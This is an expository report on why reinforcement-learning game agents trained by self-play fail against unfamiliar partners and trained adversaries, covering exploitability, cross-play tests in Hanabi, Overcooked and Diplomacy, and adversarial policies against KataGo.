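# Brittleness of game-trained reinforcement learning agents to unfamiliar opponents and adversarial policies

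## What it means for a game strategy to be robust

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program to play the board game Go. It loses to most amateur players but won most of its games against KataGo, which plays better than any human.

KataGo and the program that beat it both learned by reinforcement learning, in which an agent (a program that chooses actions) tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. In a game, the reward usually comes at the end, for winning. Agents that learned largely by playing against themselves have surpassed human experts at Go, chess, poker and some video games (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*). Whether such an agent has found a good way to play against any opponent depends on what "good" means when the score depends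 on the opponent. Game theory had terms for this long before there were strong Go programs.

### Payoffs, best responses and exploitability

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each move in each situation an agent can observe. It may put all the probability on one move or spread it over several, as when a poker player bluffs one time in ten. A payoff is the number a player receives for the outcome of the game, and $u_i(\pi_1,\pi_2)$ is player $i$'s average payoff when player 1 follows policy $\pi_1$ and player 2 follows $\pi_2$. Because this average depends on both policies, a policy has no score of its own. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, note that finding or assessing a good policy requires taking into account what the other players do.

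In a zero-sum game, such as Go, chess or two-player poker, the payoffs add up to zero, so one player's gain is the other's loss. In a common-payoff game, all players receive the same payoff, so they have every reason to help each other. *OpenSpiel* (Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues, 2019), which describes a software library for research on games, classes zero-sum games as strictly competitive, common-payoff games as strictly cooperative, and most other games as somewhere in between.

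A best response is a policy that earns the most against a given, fixed opponent. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, in which each policy is a best response to the rest, so no player gains by changing alone. In two-player zero-sum games, equilibrium is an attractive standard of robustness because it guarantees each player a minimum average payoff. Every equilibrium of such a game gives player 1 the same average payoff, called the value of the game. If player 1 follows an equilibrium policy, player 2 can do no better than to follow the matching one. Any other policy earns player 2 the same or less, which leaves player 1 with the same or more. Player 1 therefore earns at least the value on average against any opponent, regardless of its skill, habits or training.

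Policies that agents actually learn fall short of this, and exploitability measures by how much. In a two-player zero-sum game it is the amount a best response earns against a policy beyond the value of the game. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* gives the same quantity from the policy's own side, as that 2022 paper subtracts the policy's worst-case payoff from the value:

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi_1) = v - \min_{\pi_2} u_1(\pi_1,\pi_2)$$

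Rock-paper-scissors shows how little exploitability depends on a policy's ordinary results. Suppose a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. The game's value is 0, and the equilibrium policy plays each move a third of the time. Consider instead a policy that plays rock with probability 0.5, paper with 0.3 and scissors with 0.2. Against an opponent that always plays rock, it wins 0.3 of the games with paper and loses 0.2 with scissors, for an average score of 0.1. Against one that always plays scissors, it averages 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. Against one that always plays paper, it averages 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. No opponent can do better than always playing paper, so the policy's exploitability is 0.3. An agent using this policy would have a positive average score if it met only opponents that always play rock or always play scissors, but its exploitability would still be 0.3.

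For a whole set of policies, one per player, researchers often report NashConv, the sum of what each player could gain by switching alone to a best response:

$$\text{NashConv}(\pi) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\max_{\pi_i'} u_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i}) - u_i(\pi)\Big]$$

Here $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the policies of everyone except player $i$. If both players use the lopsided policy above, each earns 0 and could earn 0.3 by switching to paper, so NashConv is 0.6. OpenSpiel divides NashConv by the number of players and calls the result exploitability, which gives 0.3. *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) also averages over the two players, but *Easy as ABCs* (2024) uses the undivided sum, so its figure for the same pair would be 0.6. NashConv describes the pair of policies, not either policy alone. If the lopsided policy faces an opponent that plays all three moves equally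 often, NashConv drops to 0.3, though the lopsided policy is just as weak as before. The single-policy figure is therefore the relevant measure of a single agent's robustness.

The guarantee does not extend beyond two-player zero-sum games. Suppose two players each choose left or right, and both receive 1 if they match and 0 if they do not. "Both left" and "both right" are each equilibria with a NashConv of zero, but if a player from one equilibrium plays with a player from the other, both receive 0. As *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* cautions, in general only a collection of policies can be an equilibrium, whereas in the two-player zero-sum case a single policy can be called an equilibrium policy and is safe against any opponent.

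### What the training reward measures

Two ways of training agents for games are common in this research. In self-play, an agent plays against current or past copies of itself. In independent reinforcement learning, each agent learns on its own and treats the other learners as part of its environment. That environment changes as the others learn, so many learning algorithms are no longer guaranteed to converge.

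For all their differences, both methods reward an agent for the same kind of quantity. If $\sigma_j$ is the share of games in which the agent meets opponent $\pi_j$, training pushes up

$$J(\pi) = \sum_j \sigma_j\, u(\pi,\pi_j)$$

which is an average over the opponents met. Zhang and colleagues sort self-play methods partly by how they choose the shares. The simplest version gives the latest copy of the agent a share of 1 and every other opponent 0. Fictitious self-play, a more cautious version, draws evenly from all past copies. Independent learning puts the whole weight on whatever the other learners are doing at the moment.

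An opponent with a share of zero contributes nothing to $J$, however badly the agent would do against it, and a rare opponent contributes almost nothing. If an opponent appears once in ten thousand games and always wins, the agent's average reward is only 0.0002 lower than if the agent had won those games, and a tiny improvement elsewhere makes up for it. The same arithmetic applies to positions. The training distribution therefore determines which mistakes lower the agent's average reward. It consists of the situations and opponents the agent met in training, weighted by how often it met them.

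The rock-paper-scissors example can also show that raising the average result may make the worst case worse. Suppose the familiar opponents play rock 50 per cent of the time, scissors 45 per cent and paper 5 per cent.

| Policy | Average against the familiar opponents | Worst case | Exploitability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rock 0.5, paper 0.3, scissors 0.2 | 0.125 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| Always rock | 0.40 | −1 | 1 |
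| Each move one third of the time | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that learns perfectly from these opponents will always play rock, which more than triples its reward and raises its exploitability to the maximum. The learning worked correctly, since this policy, shown in the second row, is the best response to the opponents supplied. The only unexploitable policy in the table has the lowest reward.

Average performance against training opponents can still be a useful measure of robustness. In self-play, the opponents change along with the agent, and in a zero-sum game each copy gains by finding the other's faults. If every damaging reply eventually appeared often enough among the opponents, the average would include the worst case. Wang and colleagues point out that idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium. In practice, robustness therefore depends heavily on which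 opponents the training run produces. In common-payoff games, self-play discourages the search for faults, because a copy that probed its partner's weaknesses would lower its own reward. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) attribute the brittleness of cooperative agents to this disincentive in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*.

### Strangers, weak players and trained adversaries

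In this report, a strategy is context-invariant if its quality depends on the game's rules and payoffs, not on the opponents or presentation the agent met in training. Renaming rock, paper and scissors as A, B and C changes none of the payoffs, so it should not affect how well such a strategy does. Changing the opponent is more complicated, because an agent can meet an unfamiliar opponent in at least three different ways, which researchers and commentators often treat as the same.

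The mildest kind of unfamiliar opponent is a competent player that the agent never met in training and that nobody built to beat it. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows the usual procedure of scoring agents once against their training opponents and once against an entirely separate set. The unseen opponents follow hand-written rules in a simplified form of poker. In two other games, they are trained by reinforcement learning with an extra term that discourages them from all playing alike. A context-invariant strategy would do as well against unseen opponents as against seen ones of equal skill. A clear drop is good evidence that the agent learned to play against its training opponents in particular and not just to play the game. The lack of a drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because the score is again an average, over whichever opponents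 the experimenters collected, and fifty opponents who all play in the same style test little more than one does.

Odd or weak opponents can also cause problems, because they lead the game into situations that strong players would never create, and an agent trained on strong play may have seen hardly any of them. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) tests for something like this in a version of Overcooked, a video game in which players share a kitchen and a score. The agent works with twelve held-out partners of differing habits and competence, and in one experiment a partner with different habits takes over halfway through. In a two-player zero-sum game, a context-invariant strategy only has to keep its average payoff from falling below the value of the game when the opponent plays badly. It doesn't have to take full advantage of the bad moves.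 The equilibrium policy in rock-paper-scissors is robust in this sense even though it averages zero against an opponent that always plays rock, when playing paper would win every game.

An optimised opponent is trained solely to beat one fixed agent. Ideally, it is a best response, and the amount it wins beyond the value of the game is the agent's exploitability. A context-invariant strategy for a two-player zero-sum game would have to keep exploitability at or near zero. Nobody can check this directly in Go, because the game has roughly $10^{172}$ possible positions. Wang and colleagues explain that a trained adversary gives only a lower bound on exploitability, since a better adversary might win more, or succeed where the first one failed.

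Perfect play is out of reach in Go, so every real program has some weakness, and it is more useful to ask how much effort an attacker needs to find it. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) therefore set goals short of zero exploitability. Their agent should not make game-losing blunders that a human would avoid, and training an adversary that beats it should take a lot of computing. A more speculative goal is that the agent should be able to overcome its weaknesses by computing for longer during play. These goals are sensible, but the second depends on the attacker's methods as well as on the agent, so a better method could suddenly reduce the computing needed.

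An opponent optimised to beat one agent can easily be mistaken for a weak one. When Wang and colleagues let the public play the program that beat KataGo on a Go server for a month, it settled at about 17 kyu, the level of a novice. Unlike a novice, it had learned its moves from games against KataGo, keeping whatever worked, so KataGo's record against strong humans and other programs was poor evidence about this opponent. Low exploitability, however, does ensure that an agent loses only a little, on average, to strangers and beginners, at least in two-player zero-sum games, because exploitability limits the average loss to every opponent.

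The optimised test has to change for common-payoff games, because an adversary trained to minimise its partner's payoff no longer has a stake in the shared payoff and can simply sabotage the task. Lauffer and colleagues give a small game in which one of the adversary's actions yields −1 whatever the victim does. The adversary always picks it, and the victim learns nothing because none of its own choices could have helped. They therefore require the adversary to be rational, meaning that its policy is a best response to at least one policy a partner might have. This rules out the sabotaging action, so the adversary has to look for reasonable policies that the victim handles badly. In their example, the victim learns to mix its two actions equally, which secures an average payoff of at least 0.5 with any rational partner. This seems the right standard for cooperative play, because an agent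 that fails with a sensible partner who has different habits has a fault, which failure with a saboteur doesn't show.

A robust agent can still respond to what its opponent does. A policy assigns moves to situations, and a situation can include everything the opponent has done so far. A Go player that defends a group of stones when the opponent begins to surround it is following one fixed policy. In a repeated version of the left-or-right game, an agent that copies its partner's first choice from then on will do well with both left-players and right-players, which an agent committed in advance to one side cannot do. Reacting can also expose an agent to exploitation. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that shifts towards paper after a run of rocks will win more often against an opponent that keeps playing rock, but an opponent that expects the shift can play scissors.

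## Agents that play well only with the partners they trained with

The easiest unfamiliar partner for an agent is one that learned the same game in the same way. In 2017, Lanctot and colleagues tested agents with such partners, taken from training runs that differed only in their random seed, the number that starts a program's random number generator. The seed determines an agent's initial settings and the chance events of its training, but it doesn't affect the game's rules or payoffs, so a context-invariant strategy should do equally well with a partner from any seed.

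### The joint-policy correlation test

Lanctot and colleagues trained a pair of agents by independent reinforcement learning and then repeated the whole run several times with new seeds. Each run left one policy for player 1 and one for player 2, which had learned together. The experimenters next paired player 1 from every run with player 2 from every run and had each pairing play 100 episodes. They entered the average total reward of the two players in a square matrix, with a row for each player 1 and a column for each player 2. Cells on the diagonal show partners from the same run, and all the other cells show agents that had never met. If $\bar D$ is the mean of the diagonal and $\bar O$ the mean of the other cells, the loss is

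$$R_- = \frac{\bar D-\bar O}{\bar D}$$

A loss of 0 means that agents do as well with unfamiliar partners as with their training partners, and a loss of 1 means that they earn nothing with unfamiliar partners.

The main test game was laser tag, in which two agents move around a small walled map and fire beams of light. Each agent sees 17 squares ahead, 10 to either side and 2 behind. Hitting the other agent twice sends it back to a starting point and earns the shooter 1 point, but the target loses none. On the map called small2, agents averaged 30.44 points with their training partners and 20.03 with strangers, which is 34.2 per cent less. On the larger small4, they averaged 20.15 with training partners and 5.71 with strangers, which is 71.7 per cent less.

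| Game and map | Training partners ($\bar D$) | Strangers ($\bar O$) | Loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Laser tag, small2 | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% |
| Laser tag, small3 | 23.06 | 9.06 | 60.7% |
| Laser tag, small4 | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% |
| Pathfind | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% |

The loss grows with the size of the map, which Lanctot and colleagues connect to how much of the map is out of view. A plausible reason is that an agent that cannot see the other agent must guess its position, and could learn to do so only for the partner it trained with. (For small3, they report a loss of 62.5 per cent, but their two means give 60.7.)

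The two games at the bottom of the table show almost no loss. In gathering, agents collect apples for a point each and cannot tag each other. In pathfind, both agents earn a point when both have reached their destinations. Lanctot and colleagues presume that these games need no coordination, so the two policies are independent of each other, though they did not test this. Agents in pathfind share a payoff completely, yet it makes sense for each to walk to its own goal whoever its partner is. A shared payoff therefore makes an agent dependent on its partner only if the agent's best action also depends on what the partner does.

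The losses in laser tag also depend on how the agents are trained. Lanctot and colleagues' own method, which trains each agent against a mixture of policies, cut the loss on the small4 map to 15 per cent.

### How partners settle on a convention

The left-or-right game, which rewards two players only for matching, is small enough to show how this dependence arises. Suppose player 1 chooses left with probability $p$ and player 2 with probability $q$. Their average payoff is

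$$u(p,q) = pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

and raising $p$ slightly changes it at the rate $2q-1$. If player 2 leans left at all, so that $q$ is above one half, player 1 gains by leaning left too. That in turn makes leaning left better for player 2. A small accidental lean at the start, which the seed supplies, therefore grows until both players always choose left. In another run, the accident goes the other way and both always choose right. Each pair earns the maximum of 1, and neither has learned anything false about the game.

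Suppose now that four runs end in left, right, left and right. The joint-policy correlation matrix is

| | Player 2, run 1 | Player 2, run 2 | Player 2, run 3 | Player 2, run 4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **Player 1, run 1** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Player 1, run 2** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Player 1, run 3** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Player 1, run 4** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The diagonal cells average 1. Four of the twelve other cells hold a 1, so the twelve average one third and the loss is 67 per cent. With many runs, half of the pairings between different runs would match and the loss would approach 50 per cent. If a game has $k$ equally good and equally likely conventions, and mismatched partners earn nothing, the expected loss is $1-1/k$.

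More training does not help. Once a pair has settled on left, neither agent trains with a partner that chooses right, so doing badly with such a partner does not lower its training reward. In the repeated version of the game, the reward also does not favour the flexible policy of copying the partner, because copying a partner that always chooses left earns no more than always choosing left.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer, Peysakhovich and Foerster, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game of ten levers. Two strangers each pull one lever and get a reward only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers give a reward of 1, and the tenth gives 0.9. Nothing distinguishes the nine better levers from each other, so two strangers who each pick one of them match only one time in nine, for an average reward of 0.11. The sensible choice is therefore the 0.9 lever. Agents trained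 by self-play got 1 with their own partners but failed to coordinate with agents from other training runs. They never settle on the 0.9 lever, because partners who train together can always get more by agreeing on one of the other nine.

The authors' remedy, other-play, changes the question that training poses. A game may have symmetries, meaning ways of relabelling its parts that leave the rules and payoffs unchanged, such as swapping two levers that both pay 1. Other-play draws a relabelling $\phi$ at random in each episode and trains the agent to do well on average with a partner whose policy has undergone it:

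$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[u(\pi_1,\phi(\pi_2))\big]$$

Under other-play, a policy that always pulls one particular lever paying 1 earns an average of 0.11, because relabelling moves its partner's choice among the nine such levers. Relabelling cannot move the 0.9 lever, so the policy that pulls it earns 0.9. Other-play therefore provides a limited form of context invariance, since it removes the dependence on arbitrary labels. However, someone must specify the game's symmetries for the algorithm, and the guarantee assumes that the unfamiliar partner's designer also used other-play.

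### Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players build five coloured stacks, each running from 1 to 5, for a top score of 25. Players see each other's cards but not their own. To give a hint, a player names a colour or a number and points out every matching card in a partner's hand. Hints are scarce, and a third wrongly played card ends the game, so good partners use hints to convey more than their literal meaning. These extra meanings are called conventions, and a great many are possible.

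Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with each of four methods, using three seeds for each of four network designs, and had each pairing play 10,000 games. They started from the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), which was then the strongest reinforcement learning method for the game. They added other-play by giving each agent its own random relabelling of the colours. They also tried an auxiliary task in which the agent predicts whether each of its cards is safe to play or discard. The last column below is calculated from their results with the joint-policy correlation formula.

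| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | Loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 89% |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 36% |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 27% |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 8% |

Self-play scores are nearly identical across the four methods, so they give no reason to choose one over another, but cross-play scores range from almost zero to almost perfect. When Hu and colleagues examined the failures, they found a plain SAD agent that hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", while its partner from another training run took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

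Most of the pairings behind the 89 per cent loss differed in network design as well as seed, so the loss should not be attributed to seed alone. Hu and colleagues report that a published self-play agent, which they picked for its good cross-play, scored 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in seed. That is a loss of 12.5 per cent in a favourable case. Even within one training method, the loss depends heavily on how much the partners differ.

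Agents trained with other-play still form conventions. One of them used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", a rule that survives any relabelling of the colours because it treats them all alike. According to *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022), agents that learn by other-play tend to hint the number of a playable card, which the partner then often plays without knowing its colour. The experimenters found the equivalent convention for colours hard to obtain naturally, so they gave the agent an extra reward of 0.25 for each colour hint during the first part of training. Other-play agents therefore agree partly because the relabelling makes one family of conventions much easier to learn than another, and a partner who prefers colour hints would still be unfamiliar to them.

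Hu and colleagues then recruited 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with the best other-play agent and one with the published self-play agent, in random order and without being told anything about either. People averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. They lost all their lives in 45 per cent of games with the other-play agent and 85 per cent with the self-play agent. On matched decks, the other-play agent had the higher score 15 times out of 20, with two ties.

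Limited human skill would lower both averages, but it can't explain the 6.6-point difference between them. Cross-play results also didn't predict how badly the self-play agent would do with people, since it had kept seven-eighths of its score when paired with agents trained from other seeds. Hu and colleagues treat high cross-play scores as necessary for playing well with people, but their own figures show why they aren't sufficient. If agents from all the seeds develop similar habits, their cross-play scores will be high, but a person who lacks those habits will still have trouble playing with them.

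### Overcooked

Unlike conventions in Hanabi, which concern what a signal means, those in Overcooked concern who stands where. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a simplified version of the video game with five kitchens, most of them designed to make coordination difficult. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, dish it up and deliver it for a shared reward of 20.

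To test agents without needing a human partner for every game, the researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen and divided the recordings into two halves. From each half they trained an imitation model, which predicts what a person would do next. One model served as a training partner, and the other stood in for a human at test time, so that no agent could train with the partner it would face. They then compared three kinds of reinforcement learning agent. The first learned by self-play, the second learned within a population that regularly replaced its weakest members with altered copies of the strongest, and the third learned mainly with the imitation model used as the training partner.

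The self-play and population agents scored very well when paired with themselves but far worse with the human stand-in, with which they struggled to match even a plain imitation model. To check whether the stand-in's poor play explained the drop, Carroll and colleagues trained an agent directly with it. That agent scored much higher with the stand-in than the self-play agents did, so much of the shortfall came from the agents, although the stand-in's mistakes also limit the score.

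The habits behind the shortfall resemble those in the left-or-right game. In one kitchen with two pots, the self-play agents used only the top pot, whereas people used both. The agent would wait for its partner to take soup from the top pot while the person was filling the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents usually allowed for movement in only one direction, clockwise or anticlockwise, on any given part of the task. When a person came the other way, the two kept colliding until the person gave way.

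Carroll and colleagues also ran the experiment with 60 people recruited online, each of whom played all five kitchens with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the imitation model did better than the other two in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the remaining two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant, but smaller than with the stand-in. Carroll and colleagues guess that people narrowed the gap by learning how the agent played and adjusting to it. If so, a test with humans can understate an agent's brittleness, because the humans partly compensate for it.

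Another result suggests that reinforcement learning is not the underlying cause. In the two kitchens where the computation was feasible, Carroll and colleagues also tested a planner that computed a nearly optimal joint plan, took one step and then planned again. The planner involved no training, yet it also performed well with a copy of itself and badly with the human stand-in. Qualitatively, much of its loss seemed to come from planning for a partner that moves without delay, when people are much slower. Its results improved when the experimenters gave it an exact model of the partner. Both the planner and the self-play agents play in a way that suits a partner like themselves.

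### Diplomacy

Hanabi and Overcooked give all players the same payoff. Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players fight for control of a map of Europe, divides a fixed prize among them. A player wins outright by holding 18 of the 34 supply centres. If the game ends in a draw, the players share one point in proportion to the square of the number of centres each holds. Players give their orders simultaneously, and a unit can support another unit's attack, even a rival's. In the no-press version, players cannot talk to each other.

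In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA to play no-press Diplomacy entirely by self-play. They tested it in games with one copy of one agent and six of another, where equally good players would each average one seventh of the point, or 14.3 per cent. A single DORA averaged 11.0 per cent against six copies of SearchBot, an earlier agent that had learned from human games. A single SearchBot averaged only 1.1 per cent against six DORAs. Both agents scored below an equal share when alone, so neither result is a simple measure of strength.

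The same problem appears without any human data when DORA agents play against agents from a second training run with a different seed. One DORA from the original run averaged 7.5 per cent against six from the second, and one from the second run averaged 3.2 per cent against six from the original. These scores are 48 and 78 per cent below an equal share, losses on the same scale as in laser tag. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that each run approached a different equilibrium. Two players who both gain by attacking a third must still agree on which unit attacks and which supports, and their orders must match exactly to have any effect. An agent whose habit differs from everyone else's loses out on every such attack.

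Starting from human play did not reliably prevent this. Bakhtin and colleagues trained a second agent from networks that had first learned from human games. During training, they froze the part that proposes moves to stop it drifting. The agent averaged 36.3 per cent against six SearchBots, far above an equal share, but only 3.2 per cent against six DORAs.

The following year, *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) tested DORA and other agents against 62 people, from beginners to experts, in 200 games with one agent and six people in each. DORA's average score over its 50 games was 13 per cent, and it ranked 32nd of the 43 participants who played at least five games. Two versions of a new agent, Diplodocus, averaged 27 and 26 per cent and ranked first and third. The margins of error, about 3 or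 4 percentage points, were too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best people, but both versions scored far higher than DORA.

The training of Diplodocus closely followed DORA's, with one important change to what each player maximises:

$$\tilde u_i = u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i\,\|\,\tau_i)$$

Here $\tau_i$ is a policy that imitates human play, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the player's policy departs from it. The smaller $\lambda$ is, the more freely the player can depart from human play to pursue reward. Diplodocus trained with players that had various values of $\lambda$, and it used a small value itself in the tournament. In effect, it learned to play strongly among players whose habits were roughly human. Without the penalty, agents got worse at predicting human moves as training went on, even when they had started out imitating people.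 The payoffs alone evidently do not favour human conventions over the alternatives, so the information about which conventions people use had to come from human games.

### The same tests in 2025 and 2026

These experiments are between four and nine years old, and agents have since become much better at cooperating with unfamiliar partners. Overcooked is still the usual test of zero-shot coordination, which means cooperating with a new partner without practice. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 700 papers that use Overcooked, nearly all of which test agents with new partners in the same kitchens the agents trained in.

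In 2019, Carroll and colleagues conjectured that an agent trained on arbitrary kitchens might have to learn more general ways of cooperating. According to Zhang, Liang and colleagues, Jha and colleagues found in 2025 that self-play across many generated kitchens makes agents better partners for people. However, varying the kitchens doesn't remove conventions. Zhang, Liang and colleagues tested such agents on a foraging task, a grid version of the left-or-right game in which two players must reach and stay on the same one of two goals. The agents coped well with new goal positions but did worse with new partners. When both were new, they earned about half as much as agents that had trained with varied partners and layouts.

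In the ring-shaped Overcooked kitchen, self-play agents trained from different random seeds still split into some that set off clockwise and others that set off anticlockwise, as Carroll and colleagues had seen. Researchers now use this split by training another agent with partners of both kinds. In a test with 73 people and two kitchens it had never trained in, this agent scored significantly higher than agents trained by five other methods. People also rated it the most likely to adapt to them.

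There is some evidence that people need this flexibility from a partner. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) studied 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen. The convention that ordinary self-play finds was the best fit in only half of the moments when the right action depended on the convention in use. An agent that had learned several conventions scored higher with these people than an expert human partner did, though the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045).

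Researchers now have a better way to test Hanabi agents with unfamiliar, human-like partners without recruiting human players. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) provides such partners for two-player and three-player games. They were trained to imitate more than 100,000 human games and then improved by reinforcement learning. The paper also openly released 3,079 human games and included an agent based on the language model DeepSeek-R1 among its baselines.

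*The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) measures how much Hanabi players rely on unspoken meaning. For each card played, it computes the chance of failure given only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. If eight equally likely possibilities remain and three of them would fit, the chance of failure is five in eight. The convention gap is the average predicted failure rate minus the actual failure rate. Pairs of people on a public Hanabi site failed 26.2 percentage points less often than predicted. Pairs of hand-written programs had a gap of −0.6 points, since they mostly played cards that were certain to fit.

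Such programs are worse partners for people, even though they use nothing that a new partner could misunderstand. In older games that people played with three hand-written agents, the cards people chose had a similar chance of failure with each agent, between 38 and 41 per cent, judged on literal information alone. People actually failed 34.4 per cent of the time with the agent that did not consider what its hints would suggest, against as little as 14.4 per cent with agents that did. An agent that avoids arbitrary conventions can therefore still let its partner down, because people look for an intention behind a hint and do better when there is one.

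An unfamiliar partner would come from different code as well as a different seed, so *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) compared cross-play between seeds with cross-play between several separate implementations of other-play. It found no meaningful difference, but it tested only one game, Yokai, and one training method, which is designed to discourage arbitrary choices. Hu and colleagues' results for plain SAD, where network designs varied, suggest more caution about methods that don't discourage such choices.

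### Whether competitive strength is a separate matter

A reader interested in Go or chess might object that all of this concerns coordination. Such a reader would argue that an agent that bumps into people in a kitchen has failed to guess an arbitrary custom, which is not evidence of whether it would lose to an unfamiliar opponent.

Theory supports much of this objection. If two training runs reach different equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game, player 1 from one run is still guaranteed an average of at least the game's value $v$ against player 2 from the other, who is guaranteed at least $-v$. The payoffs add up to zero, so both average exactly that, and the mismatch between left-players and right-players cannot occur. Carroll and colleagues also use two small game trees to show that the other player's mistakes help an agent in a zero-sum game but hurt it in a common-payoff game. When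 the other player blunders, the agent receives 7 points instead of the 3 it expected in the zero-sum tree, and 1 instead of 8 in the common-payoff tree.

Laser tag does not refute the objection, even though its agents shoot at each other. A hit costs the target no points, so the two players' combined score can vary. It fell in cross-play because agents that hadn't trained together scored fewer hits. This shows that each agent's skill depended on its usual partner, but it doesn't mean a stranger would beat it.

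Games with more than two players, though, can involve both competition and coordination. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for shares of a fixed total score and only one can win, but a player who cannot fit in with the others' habits ends up with a smaller share. DORA did poorly against people because it failed to coordinate with them. Bakhtin and colleagues contrast this with six-player poker, where agents trained by self-play have beaten people, so having many players is not enough to cause the problem. It seems to arise when a player needs others' help to make progress.

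Bakhtin and colleagues also trained a version of DORA for a two-player variant with only France and Austria, which provides an unusually direct test of the objection. The map and victory condition stay the same, but there is nobody to ally with. Against top human players of this variant, who could practise against it as much as they liked beforehand, DORA scored 87 per cent over 26 games, or 78 per cent after a statistical correction for luck. As the objection would predict, the same general method that placed 32nd in a tournament of seven-player games was superhuman when it didn't need allies.

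But the researchers then held this superhuman agent fixed and trained other agents solely to beat it. The best won 90.5 per cent of its games. When DORA searched for additional candidate moves during play, the figure fell only to 85.8 per cent. Conventions cannot explain these losses, because they give no advantage in a two-player zero-sum game. Bakhtin and colleagues do not find the result surprising, because in a game with so many possible moves, beating one fixed agent is much easier than training an agent that nobody can exploit. The improvement from the extra search suggests that DORA lost partly because its trained network had overlooked good moves.

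Cross-play could not have revealed this. In a zero-sum game, the two players' rewards always total zero, so the loss formula for total reward cannot measure a loss. Lanctot and colleagues also describe a version that scores each player separately, but then whatever player 1 loses on average in the off-diagonal cells, player 2 gains. Two runs of a Go program could share a serious weakness, or have different ones that neither has learned to exploit, and their games against each other would look normal. The objection is therefore correct that a failure to coordinate does not predict defeat in a two-player zero-sum game. But this is no reason to be confident in the agent, because the guarantee holds only for an equilibrium policy, and DORA's record against people was not evidence that it had one.

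## Why winning against oneself leaves gaps

DORA became superhuman at two-player Diplomacy by playing against itself, yet an agent trained only to beat it won nine games in ten. The argument that self-play should prevent such defeats rests partly on a mathematical theorem, so the training researchers run must differ from the training the theorem describes.

### The argument for self-play

In a two-player zero-sum game, copies of an agent gain by finding each other's faults, so a successful attack should become common in training until the agent learns to defend against it. Wang and colleagues compare this to training an image classifier on images designed to fool it, which protects the classifier to some extent. They also expect self-play to find most of the easy exploits by itself, which would make the finished agent immune to them.

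The theorem concerns fictitious play, a procedure from 1951. In every round, each player finds a best response to the average of everything its opponent has played so far, and then mixes that response into its own average. Karthikeyan and Pant (2025), in *DiffFP*, write the update as

$$\bar\pi_{k+1} = \frac{k}{k+1}\,\bar\pi_k + \frac{1}{k+1}\,\pi_{\mathrm{BR}}$$

where $\bar\pi_k$ is a player's average policy after $k$ rounds and $\pi_{\mathrm{BR}}$ is its best response to the opponent's average. In two-player zero-sum games, the averages approach a Nash equilibrium, with its guarantee against any opponent.

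As an example of the procedure, suppose two rock-paper-scissors players both begin with rock and make the same choices throughout. When two moves are equally good responses, they pick the one they did not play last.

| Round | Best response added | Average policy (rock, paper, scissors) | Exploitability of the average |
|---:|---|---|---:|
| 1 | rock (starting move) | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 2 | paper | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 |
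| 3 | paper | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 1/3 |
| 4 | scissors | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 5 | scissors | 1/5, 2/5, 2/5 | 1/5 |
| 6 | scissors | 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 | 1/6 |

The pattern continues, so after 100 rounds the average has an exploitability of 0.01. But the newest best response is always a single move, and an opponent who knows it can win every game. The guarantee therefore applies only to the average, which a player could follow by picking one of its past policies at random before each game. A Go program normally plays with one trained network, usually the latest or the strongest, and the theorem doesn't cover that network by itself.

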